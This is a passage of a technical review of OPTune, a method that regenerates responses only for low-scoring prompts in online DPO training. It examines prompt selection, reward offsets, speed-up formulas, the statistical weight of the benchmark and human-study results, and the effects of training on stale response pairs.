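Still, the differences in scores between prompts partly reflect real differences in response quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of the six reward models to pick the best 30% of responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts. The selected responses had average human helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, which removes any constant c(x). Selecting by these adjusted scores lowered the average rating for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts in that dataset had better responses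 than others, and the subtraction removed this information along with the arbitrary offset.

That experiment selected good responses to keep, whereas OPTune selects prompts on which the policy can do better. Even with perfectly comparable scores, some of the worst responses would belong to prompts that are too hard for the policy or too badly written for anyone to answer well. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, treat poor responses as a sign of a poor prompt. They remove a prompt from the training set if its rejected response has a low score and the reward gap is large. With Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, this filter raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 9.4%. OPTune would tend to regenerate responses for many of the prompts that the filter removes.

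The opposite policy, discarding such prompts, does not always help either. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied such a filter to the HelpSteer3 dataset, and average benchmark scores fell by 1.08 points for a Llama model and 0.67 points for a Qwen model.

### Estimating the room for improvement

A more direct approach is to estimate how much better the policy could do on each prompt. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, start from *regret*, the difference in reward between the best possible policy and the current one. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so they sample several responses to each prompt and estimate regret as the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Both scores contain the same c(x), so it cancels out. By this measure, the itinerary would rank far above the contract question, whose scores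 never differ by more than 0.2.

They tested this measure against several others on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. After one iteration of DPO, they sampled prompts with probability proportional to each measure, had a language model rewrite them into new prompts, and trained for another iteration. The benchmarks included Arena-Hard (500 difficult prompts), MT-Bench (80 questions with follow-ups), and AlpacaEval 2.0, for which the table gives a win rate corrected for response length.

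| Prompts favoured | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal chances) | 57.5% | 8.71 | 53.43% |
| Lowest average reward | 56.7% | 8.79 | 55.04% |
| Highest average reward | 58.5% | 8.76 | 55.01% |
| Largest variance in reward | 54.8% | 8.66 | 54.58% |
| Largest difference between best and worst | 60.1% | 8.90 | 55.35% |

Favouring low-scoring prompts did slightly worse than sampling all prompts equally on Arena-Hard and slightly better on the other two benchmarks. Favouring high-scoring prompts gave similar results, so the level of the scores seems to have been a poor guide to which prompts were useful in this setting. Choosing prompts by the difference between their best and worst responses' scores did better on all three benchmarks. The variance of the scores also ignores the offset c(x) and measures much the same thing, but using it gave the lowest Arena-Hard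 result in the table, so removing the offset is not enough to make a measure work.

The comparison is only indirectly relevant to OPTune, because rewriting the prompts also had a large effect. When Ye and colleagues selected prompts by the same best-minus-worst difference but did not rewrite them, the Arena-Hard result was 55.3% instead of 60.1%. OPTune could use a similar measure without further scoring, since it already has two scores for each prompt. But with only two samples, the difference would also depend heavily on chance.

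Another possible remedy is to normalize the scores separately for each prompt. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, do this for PPO. Before training, the SFT model writes k baseline responses to each prompt, and PPO then maximizes

r(x, y) − (1/k) Σ r(x, y_base),

where the sum runs over the k baseline responses. A response earns a positive reward only if it scores higher than the SFT model's average on the same prompt. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, with people deciding the ties and inconsistent cases, the new method won more often than it lost against ordinary PPO on all four test sets, by margins of 6 to 28 percentage points.

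Other versions don't need the separate baseline responses. One formula in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other current responses to the same prompt. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which concerns image generators, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. All three methods normalize the reward that the model trains on, and none uses the result to decide which prompts need new responses.

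OPTune could adapt the idea by subtracting each prompt's average score in the first, full iteration from its current score, then ranking prompts by how much their scores had improved. This would remove the contract question's arbitrary offset. But the question's score never rises, so it would still rank near the bottom, and the policy would keep generating responses to it in every iteration.

Changing the reward model could make the original ranking more meaningful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match the average human rating of each prompt's responses as well as the differences between them. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way selected responses across prompts that were rated 0.118 points higher than those selected when training ignored the averages. It was slightly less accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt (75.3% instead of 76.1%),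 so someone choosing a reward model by that accuracy would have picked the worse one for this purpose.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. It argues that these responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes the comparisons easier to label correctly. Such comparisons would also constrain c(x), because shifting all the scores for one prompt would change some of the predicted preferences. Labellers would have to decide, for example, whether an explanation of a contract answers its prompt better than an itinerary answers a different one.

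### High scores that are mistakes

Reward models sometimes give high scores to bad responses. Full regeneration replaces such a response after one iteration, but OPTune keeps it in the training set because of its high score. Since the reward model's score for the response doesn't change, the policy trains on it again in every iteration until enough other prompts have higher-scoring responses.

Selection by score also makes overrated responses more common among the stored pairs than in the data as a whole. Suppose the true quality of the chosen responses has a standard deviation of 1 point across prompts, and the reward model adds independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5. If both follow a bell curve, the reward model overrates responses in the higher-scoring half, which OPTune keeps, by about 0.18 points on average. It underrates those in the lower-scoring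 half, which OPTune replaces, by the same amount.

Sampling luck produces the same kind of imbalance, but a lucky response is still a good one. An overrated response may be worse than the rejected response in its pair, and then each iteration pushes the policy toward the worse response. Full regeneration does not completely solve this problem, because a policy that has learned from an overrated response may generate similar ones, which the reward model will probably overrate too.

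*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives examples of bad responses that passed a reward model's check. The method removes a training pair when the reward model scores its chosen response below a new response from the policy. In some of the pairs that passed, the response continued the conversation, writing both the human's and the assistant's parts. The reward model failed to give these responses the low scores they should have received.

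The quality of the stored responses matters because the policy learns to imitate them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses online DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected responses generated by the current policy. The gradient is then close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so their quality limits how good the policy can become. OPTune keeps both responses in a stored pair, so the result does not carry over exactly, but an overrated chosen response would limit the policy in a similar way.

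Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies heavily on an accurate and consistent reward model, and that a biased one could make training worse. They do not discuss how selection concentrates the reward model's errors in the stored pairs. One safeguard would be to score the stored responses with a second reward model and regenerate those that the two models score very differently. This would add little computation, because scoring takes far less time than generation and the policy would generate new responses only for the pairs that failed the check.

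## How much time OPTune saved, and what happened to quality

Chen and colleagues report that OPTune made online training 1.27 times as fast when the policy regenerated 70% of its responses per iteration, and 1.56 times as fast when it regenerated half. Both figures follow from the share of training time spent on generation, and picking the same number of prompts at random would save just as much time. The case for picking low-scoring prompts therefore depends on whether doing so produces better models. On most tests, OPTune's models did slightly better than those trained with random selection and about as well as those trained with full regeneration, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

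### The experiment

The policy started as Zephyr-7B-SFT, which is the open model Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a public collection of chat dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 48,000 prompts at random from UltraChat's 200,000. They used a reward model that another group had trained, also built on Mistral-7B. Prompts and responses could each have up to 512 tokens. Everything ran on eight A100 GPUs. Training used batches of 128 pairs, so one pass over the prompt set took 375 parameter updates.

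Every run started from the same full first iteration. Chen and colleagues saved the resulting model and its responses, then continued for three more iterations with ρ set to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. For comparison, they also trained models by regenerating the same number of responses for randomly chosen prompts. They tested both selection methods with the ordinary DPO loss and with wDPO.

They also compared all these models with Zephyr-7B-beta, a released model that its developers trained with offline DPO on responses from several models, including GPT-4. Its training prompts and responses were different, so the comparison provides little evidence about how to select prompts.

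### Where the speed-up comes from

Let a full iteration take one unit of time, and let g be generation's share of it. At regeneration ratio ρ, generation takes ρg instead of g. The other stages still take about 1 − g, because the training set stays the same size and scoring takes almost no time. The whole iteration takes ρg + 1 − g, which equals 1 − g(1 − ρ), so the speed-up is

1 / (1 − g(1 − ρ)).

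With the measured share of 0.718, the formula gives 1 / (1 − 0.718 × 0.3) = 1.27 at ρ = 0.7 and 1 / (1 − 0.718 × 0.5) = 1.56 at ρ = 0.5, which exactly matches the reported range. Timings of real runs rarely match such a simple formula to two decimal places, so Chen and colleagues may have calculated the range from the time shares. They also plot quality against total training time, but do not explain how they got the range.

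The speed-up depends heavily on g:

| Generation's share of the time (g) | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| 0.718 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 2.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 1.82 | 2.70 |

The formula is the same as the limit for speculative decoding, with 1/ρ in place of α, because both methods shorten generation and don't change the other stages. If faster software had halved generation time, g would have been 0.56, and regenerating half of the responses would have made an iteration only 1.39 times as fast. The two speed-ups would still multiply, so an iteration would be 1.56 times as fast with the software alone and 2.17 times as fast with OPTune added.

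These figures apply to a single later iteration, but a run that starts from the SFT model also has to complete the first iteration in full. If a full iteration takes 1 unit of time, four take 4 units, while one full iteration and three at ρ = 0.5 take 1 + 3 × 0.641 = 2.92. The speed-up for the whole run is therefore about 1.37 instead of 1.56, and at ρ = 0.7 it is 1.19 instead of 1.27. At ρ = 0.5, the policy generates 240,000 responses instead of 384,000, a reduction of 37.5% rather than 50%. A longer run would come closer to the figures for a single iteration.

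Chen and colleagues note that the number of hours saved is eight times larger when counted in GPU-hours, because eight GPUs run at once. But full regeneration also uses eight GPUs, so the ratio between the two methods stays the same.

### When half the responses take more than half the time

The formula holds if generation time is proportional to the number of responses. This is roughly true of iterative training, because skipping half the prompts means running about half as many batches.

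In per-step training, by contrast, keeping the old responses for half the prompts in every batch would make each batch smaller but leave the number of batches the same. When decoding is memory-bound, a decoding step takes almost as long for 64 responses as for 128, and the batch still isn't finished until its longest response is. At the rate of very long responses that Zhao and colleagues measured, a batch of 64 would contain at least one about 76% of the time, compared with 94% for a batch of 128. When it did, it would take nearly as long as the larger batch.

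Suppose that a share f of generation time stays the same however many responses the policy skips. The speed-up becomes

1 / (1 − g(1 − f)(1 − ρ)).

If generation takes 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the speed-up is 1.67 when f = 0 but only 1.25 when f = 0.5. Training with long responses tends to have the largest f, which limits how much time OPTune can save there, even though g is also largest. Selecting prompts by score could increase f further if low-scoring prompts tend to be hard ones that need long answers.

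The limit of 512 tokens probably kept f small in the experiments of Chen and colleagues.

### Win scores on LIMA

Their main test of quality used the 300 prompts in the test set of LIMA, a dataset of open-ended requests. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of Zephyr-7B-beta. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because GPT-4 tends to favour a response for its position. Chen and colleagues then combined the two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie and calculated

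win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts.

A win score of 50 means that the model did as well as Zephyr-7B-beta. Differences between models look twice as large in win scores as in win rates that count each tie as half a win. For example, a model that wins on 50% of the prompts, loses on 30% and ties on 20% has a win score of 70 but a win rate of 60%.

With the wDPO loss, models trained at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7 had win scores comparable to full regeneration and higher than random selection at the same ratios. Scores generally rose with ρ. With the ordinary DPO loss, OPTune matched or exceeded full regeneration in iterations 1 and 3 and fell slightly behind in iteration 2. In the caption to the DPO results, Chen and colleagues identify ρ = 0.7 as the ratio that maintained performance. That ratio gave the smaller speed-up, 1.27.

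Comparing models after the same number of iterations is slightly unfair to full regeneration, which could also save time by stopping earlier. Three iterations at ρ = 0.5 take as long as 1.9 iterations with full regeneration. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting win score against training time, and conclude from the plot that regenerating half of the responses can match the win score of full regeneration.

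Another set of 300 prompts would have given somewhat different scores. The *standard error* is the typical size of such chance differences. If a fifth of the comparisons are ties and the rest divide about evenly, the standard error of a win score is about 5 points. Chen and colleagues call OPTune's advantage over random selection significant, but they report neither a standard error nor a statistical test. The advantage did appear at several ratios and with both losses, which counts in OPTune's favour, but these results are not fully independent because all the models came from the same first iteration and answered the same prompts.

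### AlpacaEval

Chen and colleagues also tested six models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. To limit the cost of using GPT-4, they included only Zephyr-7B-beta and wDPO models from the last iteration. The table also gives the models' scores on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and their averages over GSM8K and three other benchmarks.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | Average of four benchmarks |
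|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta (offline) | 13.20% | 36.24 | 56.63 |
| Full regeneration | 15.43% | 42.30 | 56.82 |
| Random selection, ρ = 0.7 | 15.39% | 42.15 | 57.27 |
| OPTune, ρ = 0.7 | 16.45% | 42.53 | 57.65 |
| Random selection, ρ = 0.5 | 15.28% | 42.00 | 57.31 |
| OPTune, ρ = 0.5 | 15.63% | 39.88 | 56.91 |

On AlpacaEval, OPTune was ahead of random selection by 0.35 points at ρ = 0.5 and by 1.06 points at ρ = 0.7. A win rate of 15.5% on 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly

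√(0.155 × 0.845 / 805) = 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. This formula is for an ordinary win rate, and the correction for length changes the error somewhat. But the estimate agrees with a published figure for a similar model. *ConfPO* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.3 points for a Mistral model trained with DPO, which had an uncorrected win rate of 16.0%.

The difference between two such win rates would have a standard error of 1.8 points if their errors were independent. Both models answer the same prompts, so part of the error cancels. Even if this lowered the standard error to 1.3 points, it would still be larger than any difference between the five online models. By the same estimate, reliably detecting a one-point difference would take more than 5,000 prompts. The AlpacaEval software calculates a standard error along with each win rate, according to *Discovering Preference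 Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), but Chen and colleagues do not report it.

The results for random selection further weaken the evidence that OPTune preserves quality. Its win rates were only 0.04 and 0.15 points below full regeneration, even though Chen and colleagues developed OPTune because reusing a random half of the responses had made the model clearly worse in their early experiments. Either the loss was much smaller in the final experiments, or AlpacaEval was not precise enough to detect it, and in both cases it means little that OPTune also matched full regeneration on this test.

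Length could also account for some of the differences. Language models acting as judges tend to prefer longer responses, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two responses. The corrected win rate is the average preference that the regression predicts for responses of equal length. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous responses, from 0.93 to 0.98.

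The correction does not completely remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Chen and colleagues do not report the lengths of their models' responses, so it is unclear whether the model trained at ρ = 0.7 wrote better responses or just ones of a more favourable length.

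Later work suggests that having too few prompts is a bigger problem than judges' inconsistent verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had language models judge the responses of ten models on AlpacaEval and two other benchmarks, and repeated each judgment ten times. With the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.3% of individual AlpacaEval verdicts changed between identical runs, but these changes mostly averaged out over a whole benchmark. When Ayyagari also allowed for the limited number of prompts, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in each ranking were statistically indistinguishable. The ten models came from four companies, so they probably differed more than the models of Chen and colleagues, which shared a starting point, a reward model and a prompt set.

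Training also adds chance variation, which a standard error over prompts does not include. A second run with the same settings would sample different responses and produce a slightly different model. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we cannot tell how much of the 1.06-point advantage would remain in a second run.

### Benchmarks with fixed answers

The three other benchmarks in the average are HellaSwag (common sense), MMLU (exam-style questions on many subjects), and TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common misconceptions). They mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, which preference training affects only indirectly, but they help detect damage, because a policy can earn higher rewards while getting worse at other tasks. None of the online models showed such damage on average, as all of them scored well above the starting model's 51.83.

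Here random selection did better than OPTune at ρ = 0.5, with an average of 57.31 against 56.91. The whole difference comes from GSM8K, where OPTune scored 2.12 points lower. On the other three benchmarks, OPTune's average was slightly higher, 62.58 against 62.41. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of about 42% has a standard error of 1.4 points, and a difference of 2.12 points could easily be due to chance. Still, it may be a sign that regenerating only the lowest-reward half of the responses somewhat hurt performance on mathematics.

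At ρ = 0.7 the order is reversed, and OPTune has the highest average in the table. Full regeneration has the lowest average of the five online models, although it requires the most generation and was meant to be the standard for the others to reach. If the benchmarks were sensitive to what fresh responses add, we would expect full regeneration to have the highest average.

Chen and colleagues also claim that OPTune at ρ = 0.7 achieved the highest scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. This is true of GSM8K, but OPTune's TruthfulQA score of 46.81 was the highest only among the online models. The offline Zephyr-7B-beta scored 50.1.

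### The human study

Chen and colleagues also asked eight student volunteers to compare responses to 50 prompts from the LIMA test set. For each prompt, they paired OPTune's response at ρ = 0.7 once with a response from full regeneration and once with a response from random selection at ρ = 0.7, which made 100 pairs. Each volunteer saw a random 50 pairs and could choose either response or call the two about the same. This should have produced 400 ratings, or 200 for each comparison.

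| OPTune (ρ = 0.7) against | OPTune preferred | Other model preferred | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full regeneration | 23.44% | 25.00% | 51.56% |
| Random selection (ρ = 0.7) | 24.07% | 14.81% | 61.11% |

These percentages cannot come from exactly 200 ratings each, because every percentage would then be a multiple of 0.5, and most are not. The comparison with random selection fits 54 ratings exactly, with 13 for OPTune, 8 for random selection and 33 ties. The comparison with full regeneration fits 64 ratings, with 15 for OPTune, 16 for full regeneration and 33 ties. Multiples of these totals would give the same percentages, so the actual totals could also be 108 or 162 for random selection, and 128 or 192 for full regeneration. Chen and colleagues may have excluded some ratings or combined those for the same pair, but they do not describe doing either.

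The number of ratings matters for the comparison with random selection. If two models are equally good and 21 people express a preference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 8 happens by chance about 38% of the time. With 162 ratings, the split would be 39 to 24, and the chance would fall to about 8%. Even the 8% figure assumes that the ratings are independent, but about four people rated each pair, and all four would probably prefer an OPTune response that happened to be much better than its alternative.

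The near-even split between OPTune and full regeneration fits the claim that OPTune preserves quality. But in both comparisons, more than half of the ratings were ties, so people often saw little difference between the models.

### Later evidence

Chen and colleagues released their results as a preprint in June 2024. As of October 2026, the preprint appears to have no journal or conference version, and no independent replication. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes OPTune as a significant improvement in efficiency, but it summarizes the original claims without testing them.

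In the closest later experiment, *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues averaged three runs of each method and included random selection as a baseline, but did not test selection by lowest reward. A direct replication would need to compare OPTune with random selection at the same ρ, over several training runs and with enough prompts to detect a difference of about one point.

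## Training again on responses from an earlier policy

When OPTune reuses a pair of responses, the policy trains, usually more than once, on text that an earlier version of itself wrote. In the 2024 experiments comparing several methods, online DPO was the most robust to stale responses. But those experiments kept the same reference model throughout, while OPTune replaces it in every iteration. After each replacement, the loss treats a stored pair as if the policy had never trained on it.

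### One pair, trained on four times

Chen and colleagues ran four iterations, so if a prompt's first pair of responses is never regenerated, the policy trains on the same pair four times.

Suppose this happens to the wine-stain pair, where the chosen response is a paragraph about blotting and the rejected one is a line recommending a hot wash. Each change of reference resets the pair's margin to 0 and its weight to 0.050. The table is an illustration based on the assumption that every pass changes the margin by the same amount.

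| Training pass | Log-probability of the paragraph | Log-probability of the line | Weight at the start | Final margin, latest reference | Final margin, SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | −60 → −57 | −45 → −49 | 0.050 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First reuse | −57 → −55 | −49 → −54 | 0.050 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Second reuse | −55 → −54 | −54 → −60 | 0.050 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Third reuse | −54 → −54 | −60 → −67 | 0.050 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

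After the second reuse, the paragraph is about 400 times as probable as the line, but the third reuse still starts at full weight. If the SFT model remained the reference, the weight would shrink with each pass. Assuming each pass moves the margin in proportion to the weight at its start, the margin would reach 1.75 after four passes instead of 2.8.

New pairs also start at full weight, but their responses change with the policy. Once the policy stops recommending hot washes, that advice stops appearing among the rejected responses. A stored pair, however, keeps training the policy against an answer it has almost stopped giving.

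One remedy would be to measure each stored pair's margin against the policy that generated it. The training program computes that policy's log-probabilities for the two responses when the pair is new, so it would only have to save two numbers per pair.

### Repetition without much staleness

Repetition and staleness can occur separately. Responses can be reused several times just after they are generated, while they are still nearly fresh, and a single pass through a large batch uses increasingly stale responses as the policy changes, even though none are repeated.

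*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested making one, two or three updates on each small batch of new responses, using online DPO to train models to summarize Reddit posts. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, more updates per batch led to higher win rates from the same number of generated responses. But at every model size, including 2.8 billion parameters, policies trained with more updates per batch had moved further from the SFT model by the time they reached a given win rate.

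Training repeatedly on the same responses thus lets the policy learn more from each one but causes more drift. The reference model in those experiments was always the SFT model, so a pair's weight could fall as the policy learned from it, which would limit the drift. OPTune removes this limit between iterations by resetting the reference model, which could make the drift larger.

### Why DPO can learn from old pairs

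PPO and GRPO estimate how to raise the expected reward of the policy's own responses. If another policy wrote the responses, the estimate is wrong unless the algorithm corrects for the difference between the two policies. DPO fits the policy's probabilities to preference labels. In its derivation, the difference in reward between any two responses equals the optimal policy's implicit margin, whichever policy wrote them. A pair from an earlier policy is therefore still valid training data, and its label is as accurate as before.

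But that describes only the optimum, which training on a limited set of pairs may not find. Training constrains the policy only on the responses in the pairs and, through generalization, on similar ones. Suppose the policy answers the wine question with either a correct paragraph or one that recommends bleach. A stored pair comparing blotting with a hot wash provides no direct evidence about bleach, but a pair of new responses might. Song et al. (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give this lack of coverage as one reason online methods can do better than offline ones, especially when the offline pairs are not diverse.

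### The same pairs in a different order

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether coverage was the whole explanation. They trained 770-million-parameter models on four preference datasets, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. Both online and offline training used IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss pushes the difference in log-probability ratios towards a fixed target instead of ever higher. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally produced better policies.

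They then saved every pair from the online runs and trained new policies on them offline. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online result, as expected. When they shuffled the pairs, performance was generally little better than with the ordinary offline dataset, even though the responses and labels were the same as in the online run. On one of the four datasets, Chatbot Arena conversations, the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result.

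Coverage over the whole run is therefore not enough, because it also matters when the policy sees each pair. But shuffling both makes responses stale and presents responses from later, better policies early in training, which never happens in OPTune.

Two other results from Tang and colleagues are more encouraging for reuse. A small amount of shuffling didn't reduce performance, though more did. Larger policies also lost less performance from shuffling on two of the three tasks where they compared sizes. OPTune's 7-billion-parameter policy is closer in size to the largest models they tested than to the smallest.

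Another experiment, by Tang and colleagues, is relevant to OPTune's practice of keeping the highest-scoring pairs. They generated pairs with the final policies from the online runs, which had very high win rates, and trained the SFT model on them offline. The resulting model was only slightly better than the SFT model. Good responses are therefore a poor source of training pairs if they differ too much from what the policy itself writes. OPTune does the reverse, training a newer policy on responses from an older one. The mismatch is smaller, but it grows each time the responses are reused.

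### How much staleness online DPO tolerated

Noukhovitch and colleagues measured staleness more directly. In each round, the policy generated N small batches of 512 samples, then trained once on each, in order. With N = 1, every response came from the current policy, while with N = 64, the last batch in each round came from a policy 63 updates old. All runs made 256 updates, and a separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model compared the final summaries with human-written ones.

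PPO did best of all the methods at N = 1 and about as well at N = 2, but got steadily worse as N increased further. Online DPO lost much less and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. It also tolerated high N better with a larger policy, but not with a larger reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy came close to its best result even at N = 64, while the 410-million-parameter policy was already far from its best at N = 16.

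The reason for DPO's tolerance is less clear. Training only on the better of two responses, without lowering the probability of the worse one, lost more quality than DPO did as the responses became staler. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a rejected response protects DPO. But when Tang and colleagues trained only on the better responses, shuffling the pairs made little difference, while it hurt performance with the loss that also uses the rejected response. The two experiments changed the data in different ways, so they do not settle whether the rejected response explains DPO's tolerance.

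OPTune's stored pairs are probably older than any responses in these tests. Each iteration has 375 updates, so even new pairs can be 374 updates old when the policy trains on them. A pair is between 375 and 749 updates old on its first reuse, and between 1,125 and 1,499 on its third. At N = 64, the policy had trained on about 32,000 samples since generating the oldest batch, compared with at least 48,000 pairs since generating a reused pair in OPTune. This comparison is rough because the learning rate also affects how much a policy changes in that time.

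### Generating and training at the same time

Asynchronous training saves time by training on somewhat stale responses. One group of GPUs generates the next batch of responses while another trains on the previous batch, and the first group then receives the updated parameters. If generation takes G seconds per step and training takes T, a synchronous step takes G + T, while an asynchronous step takes max(G, T) at best. The speed-up is therefore at most a factor of 2, reached when G = T.

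Noukhovitch and colleagues applied this to online DPO with Llama 3.1 8B, using one GPU for generation and seven for training. In the synchronous version, generation took 21 seconds per step and training took 33, so perfect overlap would have made the run 54 / 33 = 1.64 times as fast. In practice, it was 1.38 times as fast, because running both at once slowed them to 26 and 39 seconds, partly because the GPUs had to exchange responses and parameters. Elsewhere the paper reports 230 minutes for the synchronous run and 142 for the asynchronous one, which is 1.62 times as fast. Both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with responses written by people. On grade-school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model trained 1.69 times as fast asynchronously and answered 52.6% of test questions correctly, against 52.2% for the synchronous version.

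These speed-ups partly reflect how the synchronous version used its hardware. The one GPU that generated responses was idle during training, and the other seven were idle during generation. A system that uses every GPU for both stages has less idle time to eliminate.

Newer systems also avoid waiting for the longest response. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps several versions of the policy running at once. Each response comes entirely from one version, and training begins as soon as enough responses are ready. A slow response can finish during a later training step, but a fixed limit on the number of versions keeps the one generating it from becoming too old. The system processed data up to 2.12 times as fast as synchronous training, with no loss in learning.

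Asynchronous training runs generation and training at the same time but doesn't reduce the amount of generation, so OPTune could still help. Regenerating fewer responses would shorten a step whenever generation took longer than training.

### Short, even lags and long, uneven ones

In the simplest asynchronous system, the policy trains once on each response, which is always one update old. In OPTune, a response's age depends on the prompt's score, because only high-scoring prompts keep their old pairs.

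The lag also depends on how much the ranking changes. If the same prompts always scored highest, half the training set at ρ = 0.5 would still come from the initial policy in the third later iteration. Random selection, by contrast, would eventually reach every prompt. A simple calculation gives the expected ages:

| Age of the pair in the third later iteration | Random selection | Selection with an unchanging ranking |
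|---|---|---|
| New | 50% | 50% |
| One iteration | 25% | 0% |
| Two iterations | 12.5% | 0% |
| Three iterations | 12.5% | 50% |
| Average age | 0.875 iterations | 1.5 iterations |

OPTune should fall between the two columns, because prompts change rank. Its pairs are then older on average than the random baseline's, even though both methods generate the same number of responses. This could offset some of the benefit of choosing low-scoring prompts. Reserving part of each iteration's generation for the oldest pairs would limit their age without raising ρ.

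The link between score and lag also means that theories of asynchronous training may not apply to OPTune. He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, prove that a GRPO-style method converges even when a batch mixes responses of several ages. Their proof assumes that the delay does not systematically change which data reach training. They exclude systems that drop late responses, because dropping them favours short answers. OPTune ties age to reward by design, so its older training data come mainly from prompts with high scores.

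### Staleness experiments in 2026

Most of the 2026 research on stale responses uses GRPO or similar algorithms on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. These algorithms multiply a response's contribution to the update by an importance ratio, which is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. As the two policies diverge, a few ratios can become very large. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a small number of responses then dominate the update. Their method lowers the learning rate when this happens and subtracts a baseline from the rewards to reduce noise. Training remained stable with responses 128 steps old.

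Without such corrections, training can fail at much shorter lags. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, using responses generated a fixed number of updates earlier. Synchronous training was stable, but reward and accuracy collapsed around step 220 with a lag of 8 updates, step 150 with a lag of 16, and step 130 with a lag of 32. Before each collapse, successive gradients began to point in similar directions, so the updates repeated the same change and overshot.

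A lag can also slow learning without a collapse. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) limited the age of the responses that Qwen3-8B trained on. Early learning was slower with higher limits, and slowest with a limit of 8 updates. They also warn that discarding the oldest responses can remove the harder problems, whose long answers take more time to generate and so become stale sooner.

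Some algorithms tolerate responses from an earlier policy better than others. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for such responses matched or exceeded GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation while needing fewer samples. The choice of algorithm may therefore matter more than how old the responses are.

It is unclear how much of this applies to preference pairs. DPO's loss has no importance ratio, so a few huge ratios cannot dominate its updates. Repeated updates in the same direction are more likely to remain a problem, because a stored pair pushes the policy the same way in each iteration and the reset restores its full weight. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* is closer to OPTune's setting, because its tasks include preference tuning and its baselines include online DPO. It reports high accuracy even as the lag grows,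 but it replaces the DPO loss with one that suits older data.

### Giving less weight to improbable pairs

Another option is to keep the old pairs but reduce the influence of those that the policy would no longer write. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment. Imagine sampling pairs from the current policy forever and keeping only those that already appear in the dataset. Each stored pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities. WPO, short for weighted preference optimization, imitates this by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by two weights:

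L = −w(x, y⁺) · w(x, y⁻) · log σ(m).

The probability of a whole response is far too small to use directly, so the weight is an average over its tokens:

w(x, y) = exp( (1/|y|) Σₜ log [ π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / Σᵥ π(v | x, y₍<t₎)² ] ).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, yₜ is its token at position t, y₍<t₎ is the text before that token, and v runs over all possible tokens. The sum in the denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. Dividing by it keeps the weight near 1 for the policy's own responses, whether or not the policy is confident about the prompt. Training treats the weights as constants, so the policy cannot lower its loss by changing them.

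If the chosen response has a weight of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.3, the pair counts 0.27 times as much as a pair whose weights are both 1. In OPTune, this weighting could partly counteract the resets. By the third reuse in the table above, the hot-wash line's log-probability has fallen by 15. If the line has 30 tokens, that is a drop of 0.5 per token, which multiplies the line's weight by about 0.61 if the denominator stays the same.

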